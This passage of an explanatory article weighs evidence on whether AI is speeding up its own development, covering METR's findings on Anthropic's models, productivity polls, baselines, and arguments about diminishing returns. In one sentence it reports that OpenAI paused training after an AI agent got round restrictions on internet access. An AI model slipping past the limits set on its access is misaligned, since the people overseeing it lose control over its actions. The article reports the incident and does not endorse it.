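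METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the 1.9-fold acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase, in which case progress without AI would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. If growing computing power had supplied half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and had kept growing at the same pace, then progress from all other sources must have become about 2.8 times as fast.

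Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. Even if accurate, the answers would not show a self-sustaining loop. At the faster trend, the index rises by nearly ten points in four months, so a doubling of productivity in that time would be a gain of about 7 per cent per point, roughly half of what Cunningham and colleagues' central case requires.

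The pace of progress could double even if the loop has not crossed the threshold. A loop with a product of 0.56 would eventually multiply the effect of growing outside inputs about 2.3-fold, and progress could then stay at the new rate. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the rate even if staff and computing power stopped growing. Staff and computing power have both kept growing, and a year of faster progress is too short to tell the two cases apart.

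METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is no longer much help. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The horizon's doubling time has shortened to about four months, but METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic quotes METR as saying this is at the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, a model released eight months after Mythos Preview would manage 64 hours, and the existing tests could not distinguish it from one that managed 30.

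### Other possible causes

Outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says this removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make the work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too, and promises the company's own analysis. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

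Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in impressive figures. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models.

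The choice of baseline also affects the result. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20 per cent higher than the baseline, a 1.9-fold speed-up would shrink to about 1.6-fold.

Another possible cause is more spending on experiments, staff or training data, all of which can improve a model even if training computation grows no faster. The rapid growth in AI chip capacity has made many more experiments possible, and most of a laboratory's research computing goes on them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on work other than final training runs. A fair test would compare progress with the combined growth of all these inputs, but nobody outside the laboratories has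 the data.

The pauses of 2026 would tend to hide an acceleration, because they slow measured progress without making AI any less useful for research. OpenAI announced in August that it had halted some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on internet access. Anthropic stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, so a short pause cannot hide a doubling, but a long one could flatten a chart for months. If the laboratory then catches up quickly, a trend line started during the pause will be too steep.

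### Naam's argument and the replies

The best-known sceptical reading of the evidence, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by the futurist and novelist Naam (2026), came out in September, before METR's report. It argued that an explosion is not imminent. According to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research, and that progress had shown no sign of speeding up. Naam also argued that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability yields less extra speed, and further acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power.

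METR's results count against the last of these. The unreleased models make it much harder to maintain that the trend has not changed apart from one jump, which was a reasonable reading of the public models in September. Some informed observers had also expected less. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

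METR's report partly supports Naam's point about automation, since people at Anthropic said that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. But if the report's estimates are right, this assistance accounts for most of a near doubling in speed. Naam's evidence therefore shows that people are still needed, but it shows much less about how fast they can work with AI's help.

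Diminishing returns are the strongest part of the sceptical case. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists whose work Noahpinion describes, agree that progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of it has taken more resources than the last. They also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. An experiment by METR in July also suggests diminishing returns. It used NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human work cost about $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed. An AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped once it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run of one agent on one problem, so a later model might do much better.

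In an October follow-up, Naam discussed the returns from running many agents in parallel. The models already allow for these returns being poor. With the exponent of 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden use for the number of researchers, a million agents would make progress only about 63 times as fast as one. That would still be a very large gain if the agents were as good as human researchers and had enough computing power for their experiments.

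The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for an explosion by comparing AI research with mathematics. He says that in both fields a system can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that wherever this is possible, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week.

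The comparison holds best where results are easy to check. A computer can verify many proofs with little computation, and a test can show within seconds whether a new kernel is faster. But testing a new architecture may take a large training run, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a small run may not reveal its value. AI may therefore rapidly improve some parts of its own development until the parts it cannot improve account for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues note that overall progress would then stall.

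METR acknowledges that the index, too, covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating the narrow abilities that help AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate AI progress on their own while the broad ones improved much more slowly. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the three years to early 2026, though this may reflect slow adoption as much as weak abilities.
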